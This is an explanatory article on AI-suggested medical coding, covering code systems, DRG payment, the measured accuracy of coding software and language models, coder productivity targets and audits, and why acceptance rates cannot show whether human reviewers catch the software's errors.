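# Do Human Reviewers Catch AI Errors When They Are Measured on Speed? Evidence from Medical Coding

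## How AI-suggested medical coding works

Medical coding turns a patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. Health services use the codes to count diseases and plan care, and in many countries insurers and governments use them to decide how much to pay a hospital for a patient's stay. Clinical coders, also called medical coders, read notes that doctors and nurses wrote for other purposes and pick the matching codes from lists of tens of thousands.

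In AI-suggested medical coding, software reads the patient's record and suggests codes, which a coder then approves or corrects, often with an output target to meet. The coder's approval is meant to guard against the software's mistakes, but it is an open question whether it removes errors from the claim or only records that a person was present.

### The codes and what they pay for

Most hospitals record diagnoses in ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. An eleventh revision exists, but *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) found its adoption still limited. The first three characters of a code name a category of disease, and later characters add detail such as body site, severity or cause. Countries adapt the list, and the American version, ICD-10-CM, has about 70,000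 codes.

Procedures have their own code lists. American hospitals use ICD-10-PCS for inpatients, while doctors and outpatient clinics bill with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association revises every year. The 2027 edition adds 299 codes (Twenter, 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*).

American coders often hold a professional certificate, and their codes go onto insurance claims. In Britain, coders in the National Health Service (NHS) use ICD-10 with a British procedure list, OPCS. *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the job takes months or longer to learn. In Scotland, the codes go into a national data set used for statistics and planning, and a coder spends seven or eight minutes on a case. Taiwan's certified coding specialists average 22 minutes on an inpatient record, according to *Evaluating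 real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Where codes set hospital payment, they usually do so through diagnosis-related groups, or DRGs. Grouping software uses the codes for an admission to assign it to a group of similar cases. The hospital then receives a fixed sum equal to the group's weight multiplied by a standard rate. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* (Chen, Hsu and Chen, 2026) reports that more than 30 countries have adopted a DRG system.

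Removing a single code often leaves the payment unchanged. Chen and colleagues took 20 diagnosis codes with high financial stakes, deleted each one from admissions where it was a secondary diagnosis, and reran the American software that assigns admissions to payment groups. Deleting 14 of the 20 codes never changed the group. Deleting the code for acute anemia from blood loss changed it in 8.6% of admissions. Payment is therefore a poor way to detect coding errors, since many wrong codes probably don't affect it and so give nobody a reason to query them.

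In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American insurers, estimated that AI-assisted coding had helped add $942 million to its members' costs (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). About 70% of the estimated sum came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying groups (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*). The American Hospital Association rejects the analysis, saying it lacks context. Claims data alone cannot settle the dispute because they don't show whether an extra diagnosis was made up by the software or is a real condition that coders used to miss.

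### One record, from text to claim

Here is an invented discharge summary, much shorter than a real one:

> Man, 68, fell from a ladder in his garden. Fracture of the neck of the left femur. Partial hip replacement next day. Acute blood loss anemia after surgery, two units of blood. Chest X-ray clear, no pneumonia. High blood pressure, usual tablets. Prostate cancer in 2015, no recurrence.

NHS guidance divides a coder's work into four steps. The coder analyzes the record to work out what matters, locates candidate terms, assigns codes, and verifies them against the rules. One American rule restricts the codes to conditions that affected the patient's care during the stay.

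Software takes over most of the first three steps. It shows the coder a list of codes, often highlighting the phrase that supports each one. The table below shows a possible list for this patient, with the correct answer in the last column.

| Software's suggestion, in order | Highlighted evidence | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| D62, acute blood loss anemia | "blood loss anemia" | Right code, but it belongs after the fracture |
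| S72.009A, fracture of neck of femur, side unspecified | "fracture of the neck" | S72.002A, left side |
| J18.9, pneumonia | "pneumonia" | No code |
| C61, prostate cancer | "prostate cancer" | Z85.46, history of prostate cancer |
| I10, high blood pressure | "high blood pressure" | I10 |
| No suggestion | None | Codes for a fall from a ladder and for the place |

A careful coder accepts the blood pressure code and makes five corrections. The pneumonia code is unsupported, because the word appears only where the doctor rules out the disease. The fracture code isn't detailed enough, though S72.001A would be worse, since it means the right femur; the three codes differ by one digit. The cancer code is for a current illness, but the patient's cancer is in the past. The anemia code is correct but in the wrong position, because the first diagnosis, on which the payment group depends heavily,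 should be the condition that mainly caused the admission. The software suggested no codes for the fall, so the coder adds codes for the cause of the injury and the place where it happened. The coder then checks the procedure code for the hip operation in the same way and submits the record.

These corrections take unequal effort. To reject pneumonia, the coder needs to read only the line around the highlighted word. But nothing on the screen points to the ladder, so the coder can find it only by reading the whole record, which is the work the software is meant to save.

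Accepting the pneumonia code would be a *commission error*, which means accepting a wrong suggestion. Submitting the list without the fall would be an *omission error*, which means failing to add a code that the software did not suggest. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can lead to both errors. But coders who work without software also pick wrong codes and overlook things, so evidence of bias requires a comparison with coders who never saw the suggestions.

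The highlighting can also mislead coders. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) tested a specially trained model on artificial patient records using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrong and missing codes. The model scored 0.704 for exact diagnosis codes and 0.629 when it also had to locate the supporting passage. Some of its correct codes therefore came without correct evidence, and a coder who checks only the highlighted words could reject a code that the record supports.

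### Assisted and autonomous coding in 2026

The hip patient's record went through *computer-assisted coding*, in which software suggests codes and a human coder accepts, changes or rejects them. In *autonomous coding*, software assigns the codes and sends the claim without a human looking at that record. A hospital can use both. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* describes hospitals where routine kidney dialysis visits are coded automatically, while CODEXA, a tool still in validation, helps coders with more complex admissions. Vendors have also begun to sell autonomous coding for inpatient stays. *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* (Pennic, 2026) reports one such product, launched in October 2026, with a processing time of under 90 seconds.

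The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed AI tools for medical documentation and coding in July 2026. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) describes tools that suggest codes for human review as "already in widespread use" and finds few independent studies of their accuracy. The review's only figure for coding accuracy, more than 95% at a five-hospital system, comes from the software's developer. GAO also says newer tools could make human coders faster or replace them entirely.

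### How accurate the software is on its own

Published tests of language models, the technology behind chatbots, give much lower figures than 95%, though they rarely measure the same thing. One test, published in the *Journal of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons* in August 2026, used 90 hand-surgery charts to compare ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini. The models got 91.5% of CPT procedure codes right but only 23.9% of ICD-10 diagnosis codes, according to HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* (2026). The most common diagnosis error was a wrong or missing side. Carpal tunnel syndrome, for example, has separate codes for the right arm, the left arm and both, plus an "unspecified" code that coders should rarely use under American guidelines.

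Both numbers should be read with caution because the charts covered just three common operations, which makes choosing a procedure code easy, and the two ChatGPT versions date from 2022 and 2023. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models for CPT Coding Assignments* tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 28 orthopedic notes of mixed difficulty, and their F1 scores for CPT codes were between 57% and 66%.

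A July 2026 study in *Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery – Global Open* also scored human coders on the same cases as the models. It used 120 operative reports, 40 at each of three levels of complexity. A panel of two surgeons and two billing specialists set the correct CPT codes, and an answer counted as right only if the whole set matched, with nothing missing and nothing extra. HCC Buddy's *General-purpose AI coded complex surgery at 5% to 12.5% exact-match* (2026) gives these results:

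| Who or what coded | 1–2 codes | 3 codes | 4 or more codes | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| External professional coders | 65.0% | 40.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| ProCode, a specialized tool | 100.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

Much of the drop from left to right follows from the scoring rule. If a coder gets each code right with probability *p*, and the codes are independent, the chance of getting all *n* codes right is *p* to the power *n*. At 90% accuracy per code, a four-code report is fully correct only 66% of the time. The human coders' 22.5% on the hardest reports would correspond to roughly 69% per code on a four-code report. Part of the reason a vendor can quote 95% while a researcher reports 30% may also be that the vendor is counting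 individual codes and the researcher is counting whole records.

ProCode's lead is weak evidence that software codes better than people. Six of the study's eight authors have ties to the company that makes ProCode, and the test reports came from the company's own data. The human coders had one pass at each report and could not ask the surgeon questions, as they often would at work. The coders' score does suggest that professional coders and an expert panel often disagree about the full set of codes for a complicated operation, so a reviewer's "correct" answer may be in dispute.

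Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, has tested newer models on a different benchmark, *MedCode*, which uses 2,755 hospital records. Two certified coders coded each record independently and then resolved their differences. By October 29, 2026, Vals AI had scored 107 models on diagnosis codes. Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 59.06% and Gemini 4 Argon at 58.80%. Later releases did not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 49.80% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 48.84%.

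Most of the errors on MedCode were codes that the model missed completely, and very few came from confusing the main diagnosis with a secondary one. This is a problem for anyone relying on review, because a missing code leaves the reviewer nothing to reject. The mix of errors varies with the kind of software. Chen and colleagues sorted the errors of six older neural networks and found that surplus codes were the largest class, at 33 to 36% of errors, while complete misses made up 18 to 23%.

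Giving models access to the coders' reference books helps only partly. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that could search the official index, code tables and guidelines. On rare codes, the F1 of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.182 to 0.354 with these tools. On injuries and their external causes, no model with the tools scored an F1 above 0.363. Between 66 and 86% of the codes that the models missed in this category had never appeared in their searches. The models were especially weak on codes for the place of an accident, because the guidelines call for them even when nothing in the note prompts a search.

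Some apparent software errors are human errors. *AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity* (Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo) compared a commercial tool's codes with those of human coders for 18,515 stays in 2025 at a university hospital in Liège, Belgium. Both sets of codes led to the same payment group in 10,312 stays, or 56%. Twenty-five professional coders then reviewed 2,563 stays that the software had rated as more severe than the human coders had, and found that many of the additional diagnoses were valid.

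Even with some allowance for that, the software leaves reviewers many wrong codes to catch and missing codes to add. In South Australia, CODEXA's overall F1 was 71%, but it dropped to 58% without the easy dialysis visits. On the remaining complex admissions, about 35% of the codes it suggested were wrong, and it missed about 44% of the codes it should have found.

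## How coders are timed, paid and audited

Coders can catch the software's mistakes only by reading the record, and their employer usually decides how long they have to read it. Many hospitals set a *throughput target*, the number of records a coder has to finish in an hour or a day. Many also expect about 95% of the coding to be right, but they audit only a small sample of the finished records, while the throughput target applies to all of them.

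### Targets for each type of record

The University of Toledo's *Coding Productivity/Quality Review Standards* (2019) give a full set of targets for coders at an American hospital:

| Type of record | Target per hour | Time per record |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stay | 2 | 30 min |
| Observation stay | 3.5 | 17 min |
| Outpatient surgery | 4.5 | 13 min |
| Emergency visit | 9 | 6 min 40 s |
| Recurring outpatient treatment | 15 | 4 min |
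| Outpatient diagnostic test | 35 | 1 min 43 s |

The times for outpatient surgery and emergency visits also include entering charges and abstracting (copying other facts from the record into the hospital's database). For a diagnostic test, a coder has less than two minutes to open the record, read it, judge any suggested codes and submit it.

Canadian targets look tighter. For *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information*, Lucyk, Tang and Quan (2017) interviewed 28 coders in Alberta, where the daily load ran up to 30 inpatient charts or 180 outpatient and emergency charts. At that maximum, a seven-and-a-half-hour day allows 15 minutes for each inpatient chart or two and a half for each of the others. *Field testing a new ICD coding system* gives the expected time for an acute-care chart in Calgary, Alberta, as 15.6 minutes. That is about half of Toledo's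 allowance, though American coders work with different code lists and billing rules.

The Scottish figure of seven or eight minutes a case comes from Dong and colleagues, who give about 60 cases a day as a coder's usual output, not as a target. They also report that a department of 25 to 30 coders finishes more than 20,000 cases a month. Over 20 working days, that is roughly 33 to 40 cases per coder per day, so 60 seems to be above average.

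There is no good figure for how many coders work to a target or what a typical target is. Brooks points out in *Measuring Coder Productivity* that the United States has no national standard for cases per hour. The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), a professional body for coders, had well-established inpatient standards until American hospitals switched to ICD-10 in October 2015. About four years later, Lower and Fenton wrote in *AHIMA Seeks More Coders for Participation in Productivity Survey* that none of the standards published since the switch were based on scientific research.

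Measurements of actual coding time are better. Ciox Health, which codes for American hospitals, automatically timed its coders on more than 320,000 inpatient records. The average fell from about 44 minutes per record in October 2015 to 37.5 minutes in July 2016, according to ICD10monitor's *Optimizing the Monitoring of ICD-10 Coding Productivity*. Even the later figure is a quarter longer than Toledo's half hour. Compared with Ciox's own records under the old codes, output was down about 22% in the first five months after the switch to ICD-10 and 11% in the next five. AHIMA had recommended a much higher rate for the old codes than Ciox's coders achieved. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) reports that Ciox's output in early 2016 was 50% below that recommended rate. By 2019, 45% of coders who measured their output in records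 per hour averaged one to two, according to a survey described in ACDIS's *CDI collaboration aids coding productivity, survey shows*.

Outpatient work goes much faster. Software logs in 3M's *How are my numbers?* show that coders spent 3.15 minutes per outpatient chart in June 2015 and 3.59 minutes that December. In a small poll reported in ICD10monitor's *New Coding Study Reveals E&M Encounters per Hour*, coders averaged 16.3 office visits an hour.

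These averages hide a wide spread, and a flat target treats every record alike. At Ciox, a stay of one or two days took about 28 minutes to code and a stay of more than 10 days took over an hour. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh turned the Ciox data into a formula for planning staff:

minutes per record = 19.166 + 6.650 × case mix index + 1.743 × average length of stay in days

The case mix index is the average payment weight of a hospital's patients. A hospital with an index of 1.3 should expect coders to spend 33 minutes per record if the average stay is three days, and 38 minutes if it is six days.

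Even a target adjusted in this way would fit individual records badly. *Data Analytics of Codified Patient Data* (Alakrawi, 2017), a Pittsburgh dissertation that also used Ciox data, tested six predictors of coding time: length of stay, case mix, payment weight, hospital size, teaching status and trauma status. Together they explained only 17.5% of the variation. The rest presumably comes from differences between coders and other differences between records, such as how messy the notes are.

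### When saved time becomes a higher target

Suggested codes cut the time per record by 22% in an often-quoted 2013 study at the Cleveland Clinic. At that rate, a coder can finish 28% more records in an hour (1/0.78 = 1.28). Whether the review improves depends on whether coders can spend the saved time checking codes or have to use it to finish more records.

Suppose the software cut the time to code Toledo's inpatient records by 22%. A record that took 30 minutes would then take 23.4. If the target stayed at two records an hour, the coder would have 6.6 spare minutes per record and could use them to read the pages where the software highlighted nothing. With a target of 2.3 an hour, the coder would have 2.7 spare minutes. With a target of 2.56, the whole saving would go to coding more records, leaving no time for extra checking.

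Evidence that employers do this is thin. Baldwin's *Computer-Assisted Coding Gives a Boost* relays one early account, from a 2010 conference, about Eastern Maine Medical Center, a pilot site for 3M's coding software. After the software arrived, the hospital's inpatient coders went from 1.19 charts an hour to 1.71, which is 44% more charts per hour, or 30% less time per chart. The hospital also cut the number of inpatient coders from eight to seven.

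With the same number of charts to code, a 30% saving would have let the hospital manage with five or six coders. It kept seven, so part of the gain went to other work, probably clearing unbilled charts, since the money owed to the hospital fell from $2.7 million to $1.5 million. The account shows the hospital using its gain for output, staffing and cash flow, but it gives no accuracy figures and doesn't state the coders' target before or after.

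The University of Toledo's hospital is a small counterexample. By 2019 it was counting its coders' output with the reporting tool in a computer-assisted coding product, and its managers had to review the targets at least twice a year. A later, undated draft of the university's *Coding Productivity/Quality Review Standards* still sets the inpatient target at two records an hour, with the caveat that production will vary with the length of stay and the complexity of the record.

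### Hourly pay with a quota

Most American coders earn an hourly wage, according to a 2010 survey by AAPC, an association of coders (cited in Alakrawi). Employers can also pay a bonus for output above a threshold, or a fixed fee per record, but there are no good figures on how common either is.

A quota backed by penalties can pressure hourly coders to work quickly, much as a fee per record would. At Toledo, managers check each coder's output and accuracy every month. A coder who misses either standard faces disciplinary action and has to work on site for at least a month, until both figures recover. Coders also can't train for a new type of coding until they consistently meet both standards in their current one.

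When coders are paid per record, every extra minute of checking costs them money. The effect of a quota depends on how close the coder is to meeting it. A coder who is comfortably ahead loses nothing by slowing down to read, while one who is just behind has a strong reason to skip the check.

The Alberta interviews show what coders skip to meet a quota. One coder estimated that up to 80% of charts arrive without a discharge summary, the doctor's summary of the stay. Coders should reopen the record when the summary arrives, but Lucyk and colleagues found that coders had too many charts to do this. Coders under a quota may also use an "unspecified" code when a detail is hard to find. Both shortcuts save time that managers can measure, but they cause errors that will probably never be discovered. Accepting a plausible suggestion from software without reading the record would be a similar shortcut,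 although these interviews were about coding in general, not about reviewing software's suggestions.

### What a 95% accuracy score means

Toledo requires at least 95% accuracy every month on both inpatient and outpatient work. For The Record (2019), an American trade magazine, describes 95% as the widely accepted standard for quality, but quotes a warning that hospitals often calculate accuracy from different data. But in a survey in 3M's *Computer-Assisted Coding*, 73% of respondents defined accurate coding as 90% or more, and only 33% as 95% or more.

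Two coders who both score 95% can differ greatly in accuracy if their auditors count different things. CAERT's *Accuracy and Productivity*, a teaching text, measures accuracy as the share of reviewed records with no errors. An auditor could instead count individual codes, which is a much easier test, as the operative reports in the previous section showed. With ten codes per record, a coder would need to get about 99.5% of codes right for 95% of records to be free of error. The score also depends on how many characters of each code are checked. In Scotland's assessment for 2019–2020, main diagnoses were 92.5% accurate to three characters but 88.8% accurate to four, as Dong and colleagues report.

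Luck has a large effect on audit scores when samples are small. Toledo's policy doesn't fix a sample size, so suppose an auditor reads 30 records per coder each month and marks each one as right or wrong. Two wrong records give a failing score of 93.3%. A coder whose true accuracy is 95% would fail in about 45% of months, and a coder whose true accuracy is 90% would pass in about 18%. Coders who have seen a careful colleague fail and a careless one pass have some reason to doubt that extra care will improve their scores.

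Many audits also let the auditor see the original codes. The auditors in Alakrawi's sample of 1,010 cases saw them and scored the coding as about 94% accurate; the dissertation lists this access as a possible source of bias. *Independent recoding* avoids the problem by having a second coder work without seeing the suggestion or the first coder's answer. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when experts recoded 445 records this way at a Malaysian teaching hospital, only 76.4% of the main diagnoses matched.

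The two studies differ in country, code list and much else, so the gap between 94% and 76% doesn't measure the effect of hiding the coder's codes from the auditor. But there is good reason to worry about audits that show the codes, because an auditor checking a coder's list is in much the same position as a coder checking the software's list. If one can miss a wrong code that looks plausible, the other probably can too, and the audit will then count the error as a correct code.

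### Does speed cost accuracy in manual coding?

Managers tend to assume that coders become less accurate when they work faster. In August 2010, For The Record warned coding departments that more speed "takes a toll on accuracy." The research on whether this is true of coders is weak.

The most direct test is in Alakrawi's dissertation, which found that longer coding times went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.316. But the accuracy scores came from audited cases under the old ICD-9 codes, while the times came from Ciox's ICD-10 cases, and Alakrawi matched the two by payment group. Alakrawi acknowledges that using different records violates an assumption of the statistic. At best, the result shows that coders are more accurate on the kinds of case that take longer. It doesn't show whether a coder who hurries makes more mistakes.

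Other studies measure coder volume or days to completion, which are different from coding speed. *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* compared high-volume and low-volume coders in Calgary and found no difference in the validity of their data. The study used volume as a measure of experience, not of time spent per chart. In Malaysia, Azzeri and colleagues found that records finished within three days of discharge were more accurate than later ones (79.4% against 68.5%). They counted the days until coding was final, and the later records may have been those with missing documents or complicated cases.

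Comparisons of fast and slow coders are also hard to interpret because people get faster as they get better. In the Calgary trial of ICD-11, average coding time fell from 23.6 minutes per chart to 9.9 over nine months as the coders got used to the new system. A fast coder may be skilled or careless, and coding time alone doesn't show which. Separating the two requires an experiment in which the same people work under different time limits, and most such experiments have been done outside medical coding.

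### Why effort goes to the work that gets counted

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set it out in 1991, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can reward only what it can measure. Suppose that output is easy to count and that checking can't be measured at all. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on output, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on checking. Let *k* be the amount of checking effort that each extra unit of effort on output draws away. The best reward for output is then proportional to

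B₁ − *k*B₂

The reward for output should be weaker when the checking it crowds out is more valuable. If *k*B₂ is as large as B₁, a flat wage is best for the employer.

In the model, workers respond to pay and dislike risk, and effort on one task makes effort on the other harder. This last assumption fits coding well, because time spent on an old consultation note is taken from the next record. Workers in the model also do some of the unrewarded task for its own sake, since otherwise they would do no checking on a flat wage.

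Unlike in the extreme case, hospitals do measure coding accuracy. But they measure it on a sample, with the noise described above, while the software counts every finished record.

An invented example shows how large the imbalance can be. A coder earns a fee per record and makes $0.50 a minute at normal pace. Spending three extra minutes on a record costs the coder $1.50 in lost fees. Say those minutes cut the chance of an uncaught error in the record from 30% to 10%, and the hospital audits 2% of records and fines the coder for each error it finds. The extra minutes pay for themselves only if

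fine × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.10) ≥ $1.50

so the fine has to be at least $375, or twelve and a half hours' pay. With a fine of $50, the three minutes would save the coder an expected 20 cents. Auditing more records helps: at an audit rate of 10%, a fine of $75 would be enough.

When a record takes longer, a coder with an hourly wage and a quota loses output instead of fees. At Toledo, three extra minutes per record would lower a coder's rate from 2 an hour to 1.8 for inpatient records, and from 9 an hour to 6.2 for emergency records. The emergency rate would then be nearly a third below target.

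But coders have reasons other than fines to do careful work. Ninety percent of the coders in the Ciox study had a professional credential, which many would be afraid to risk. A coder who fails Toledo's accuracy standard faces discipline, and the University of Toledo's *Coding Non-compliance* (2025) restates the hospital's commitment to ethical and accurate coding. Coders can also care a great deal about their work. One of the Alberta coders was told to code from the diagnosis on admission because the final one wasn't available, and no longer felt comfortable working there because "my coder number is on it."

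This reply is partly right, because the calculation above assumes a coder who cares only about money, and few people do care only about money. But the Alberta coder knew that the codes were likely to be wrong. Someone who approves a believable suggestion after a quick look usually doesn't know that anything is wrong, so their conscience is less likely to stop them. The threat of discipline is also weaker for some coders than for others, since a coder safely above 95% can make another error without falling below it.

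Santos, Pimenta and colleagues (2026), in *Why is the data quality of hospital morbidity so heterogeneous?*, surveyed coders in Portugal, who named financial incentives for quality and frequent internal audits among the priorities for better data. This isn't strong evidence that such incentives would work, because only about 11% of the people invited replied and workers can be expected to favor a bonus. Portuguese coders are also doctors, most of whom code part-time, and the median respondent coded for eight hours a week.

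### Revenue and false claims

Hospitals also have a financial interest in which errors coders let through, because some raise the payment and others lower it. *Upcoding* means choosing codes that make a patient look sicker, or the treatment more costly, than the record supports. It has appeared in many countries that pay by diagnosis group, according to *Research on the Primary Factors Influencing the Quality of Clinical Coding* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025).

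The hip patient's case from the previous section shows how the incentives differ between errors. American payment rules class pneumonia as a major complication, so accepting the false pneumonia code could move the stay into a higher-paying group. The insurer would have a reason to look for that error. The hospital has a reason to look for real complications that were missed, because missing one could cost it money. Neither side would have a financial reason to look for the missing codes for the fall.

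Payment can also affect how much time coders spend on a record. For The Record suggested in 2010 that managers might set different productivity standards for different payers when few of a hospital's cases were paid by DRG, though it advised caution because of the loss of accuracy. A department that did this would spend less time on records whose codes had less effect on its income.

Whether coders feel pressure to increase revenue depends partly on how they are paid. According to a 2007 comparison of payment systems cited by Alakrawi, there are fewer opportunities for upcoding where hospitals can't be run for profit and where coders' salaries don't depend on the payment group that results from their coding. According to the same comparison, the American system is more open to upcoding than the Australian one.

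Legal and financial risk creates the opposite pressure. Medicare's recovery audit pilot is the clearest documented case of enforcement in this material. Medicare, the American public insurance program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, hired contractors to look for wrong payments and paid them a share of what they found. In about two and a half years, the claims part of the pilot corrected $1.3 billion in errors, before appeals, and 96% of that was overpayment.

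The 96% doesn't mean that nearly all coding errors favor hospitals. Critics pointed out that the fee gave contractors a reason to look for overpayments in particular, and the total included claims that were wrong for reasons other than coding. The problem areas included wrong main diagnoses, and stays in which a single secondary diagnosis had put the patient into a higher-paying group. A reviewer can cause the second problem by approving one unsupported suggestion.

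The False Claims Act can have heavier consequences than repayment. It makes organizations liable for false bills to the federal government if they know a claim is false, or if they show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. Prosecutors don't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. Frank Cohen, a statistician at the consultancy VMG Health, argues in ICD10monitor's *The Algorithm Coded Claim* that automation increases this risk, because a software flaw repeats across thousands of claims and forms a pattern, while human coders' mistakes are scattered. Medicare already screens every claim in its traditional fee-for-service program for unusual patterns before paying.

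A hospital can't escape liability by blaming the vendor. Cohen's first recommendation for autonomous coding is a documented human review that is more than "a rubber stamp." By that standard, a coder's approval alone doesn't protect a hospital. Software that counts output could also show how long each approval took, and a long run of approvals lasting a few seconds each would weaken a hospital's claim that it had checked its bills. This is an inference from the law's wording, and no court has decided the point in any case described here. Still, it gives the hospital its own reason to leave coders some of the time that the software saves.

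## What an acceptance rate can and cannot tell you

The software that times coders also records what they do with its suggestions. A hospital can use those records to calculate the software's *acceptance rate*, the share of suggested codes that reviewers keep, right or wrong. The rate is easy to collect, but it depends on the reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's, and a hospital can't separate the two using the rate alone. Vendors and managers still often treat it as a measure of the software's accuracy.

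### What the software logs

Dolbey's *User Reports*, part of the manual for an American coding product, describes a report that sorts each coder's final codes by how they got onto the record. "Accepted" codes are suggestions the coder assigned unchanged, and "edited" codes are suggestions the coder changed before assigning them. "Added" codes are ones the software had not suggested, and "direct" codes are ones the coder entered by hand even though the software had suggested them.

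The report has no category for rejected suggestions because it covers only final codes. A coder can reject a suggestion just by not assigning it, and an unassigned suggestion looks the same whether the coder considered it or never saw it.

How corrections are counted can change the acceptance rate a great deal. In the hip patient's case, the careful coder kept two of the five suggested codes (anemia and high blood pressure), corrected two (the fracture and the cancer) and rejected one (pneumonia). The acceptance rate is 40% if corrections count as rejections and 80% if they count as acceptances. The calculations below count them as rejections because the original suggestions were wrong.

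Some vendors divide by a different total. 3M Health Information Systems' *About accuracy…* defines the "coder agreement rate" as the share of final codes that the software had suggested. The careful coder's record has six diagnosis codes, two of which the software suggested, so the agreement rate is 33%. A coder who forgot the two codes for the fall would score 50%, and one who approved the whole list unread would score 100%.

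Vendors use such numbers to judge the software because the alternative is to pay someone to code the records again. Wilcox (2022), in an article for the coding reference service Find-A-Code, explains that the software's recorded accuracy rises when coders accept a suggestion and falls when they reject one. Dolbey's *Tuning* describes software that deliberately suggests too many codes, including ones for allergies and family history. Dolbey therefore measures accuracy by how often coders have to add a code the software missed, and calls this the industry standard. It also recommends using its reports on coders' use of suggestions alongside an audit.

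### The published figures

Few figures have been published, and they measure different things. Several come from *An aerial perspective*, *Coder Acceptance data* and *Man vs. the Machine*, which 3M Health Information Systems posted in 2016 and 2017 about its own tool. Another comes from *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025), which compared software with coders on 2,632 hospital stays in Taiwan. An opinion piece in HIT Consultant (2026) gives a figure for doctors choosing from suggested diagnoses.

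| Setting | Figure | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two example hospitals | 69% and 72% | Suggested codes that were correct | 3M Health Information Systems |
| The same two hospitals | 66% at both | Final codes that the software had suggested | 3M Health Information Systems |
| One hospital system | 69% | Final codes that the software had suggested | 3M Health Information Systems |
| The same system | 39% | Final codes that coders added through the tool | 3M Health Information Systems |
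| Heart failure stays at one organization | 60% to 90%, depending on the coder | Final codes that the software had suggested | 3M Health Information Systems |
| Taiwanese hospital, 2023 | 11% to 20%, depending on the month | Records where every software code matched the coder's | Lu and colleagues |
| American health system | About 70% | Not stated ("provider selection rate") | HIT Consultant |

Only the first row is close to an acceptance rate as defined above. 3M calls this figure precision, and 3M Health Information Systems' *About accuracy…part 2* reports it for hundreds of facilities. Recoding records at that scale would take a lot of work, so "correct" presumably means that the coder kept the code. The two hospitals may be made up for illustration.

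These figures don't show how many errors the reviewers caught, because none comes with an independent measure of how many suggestions were wrong. A doctor in a hurry can also select a plausible diagnosis without much thought, which weakens the claim in HIT Consultant's article that its 70% figure "reflects trust" because doctors don't select recommendations they don't believe in.

At the hospital system in the table, coders entered 30% of the final codes by hand even though the software had already suggested them. One coder there agreed with the software on 68% of final codes but added only 1% through the tool. 3M treats this as room for improvement, but the coder's habit may be an advantage for judging review. If the coder worked from the record and arrived at the same code, the match is better evidence that the code is right than a click on the suggestion would be.

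In the Taiwanese data, whether the software appeared to improve between February and April 2023 depends on the measure. The share of records with a complete match rose from 11% to 20%, but the share in which the software missed the coder's main diagnosis also rose, from 24% to 32%.

*Uptake*, the share of records coded with the tool switched on, does not measure how many suggestions coders kept. A coder could use the tool on every record and reject most of its suggestions. Dai and colleagues report that uptake in their Taiwanese trial passed 90% in the third month, but they give no acceptance rate per code. The share of visits that get any suggestions (95% and 76% at 3M's two example hospitals) does not measure acceptance either, since it depends largely on whether the hospital's documents reach the software in a form it can read.

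### One acceptance rate, two very different reviewers

The acceptance rate, *A*, depends on three other rates:

- the *AI error rate*, *e*, is the share of suggested codes that are wrong
- the *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects or corrects
- the *false rejection rate*, *f*, is the share of right suggestions that the reviewer rejects.

Right suggestions make up 1 − *e* of the list, and the reviewer keeps 1 − *f* of them. Wrong suggestions make up *e* of the list, and the reviewer keeps 1 − *d* of them. Adding the two gives

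*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)

Many combinations of *d* and *f* produce the same *A*. Suppose that two reviewers each get 10,000 suggestions, of which 500 are wrong (*e* = 5%):

| | Good reviewer (*d* = 80%, *f* = 1%) | Poor reviewer (*d* = 20%, *f* = 4.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong codes rejected | 400 | 100 |
| Right codes rejected | 95 | 399 |
| Acceptance rate | 95.05% | 95.01% |
| Wrong codes left | 100 | 400 |

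The poor reviewer does more harm than good. Approving the whole list unread would leave 500 errors. This reviewer leaves 400 wrong codes and removes 399 right ones, which makes 799 errors if losing a right code is as bad as keeping a wrong one. A manager who saw only the acceptance rates would think the two reviewers were equally good.

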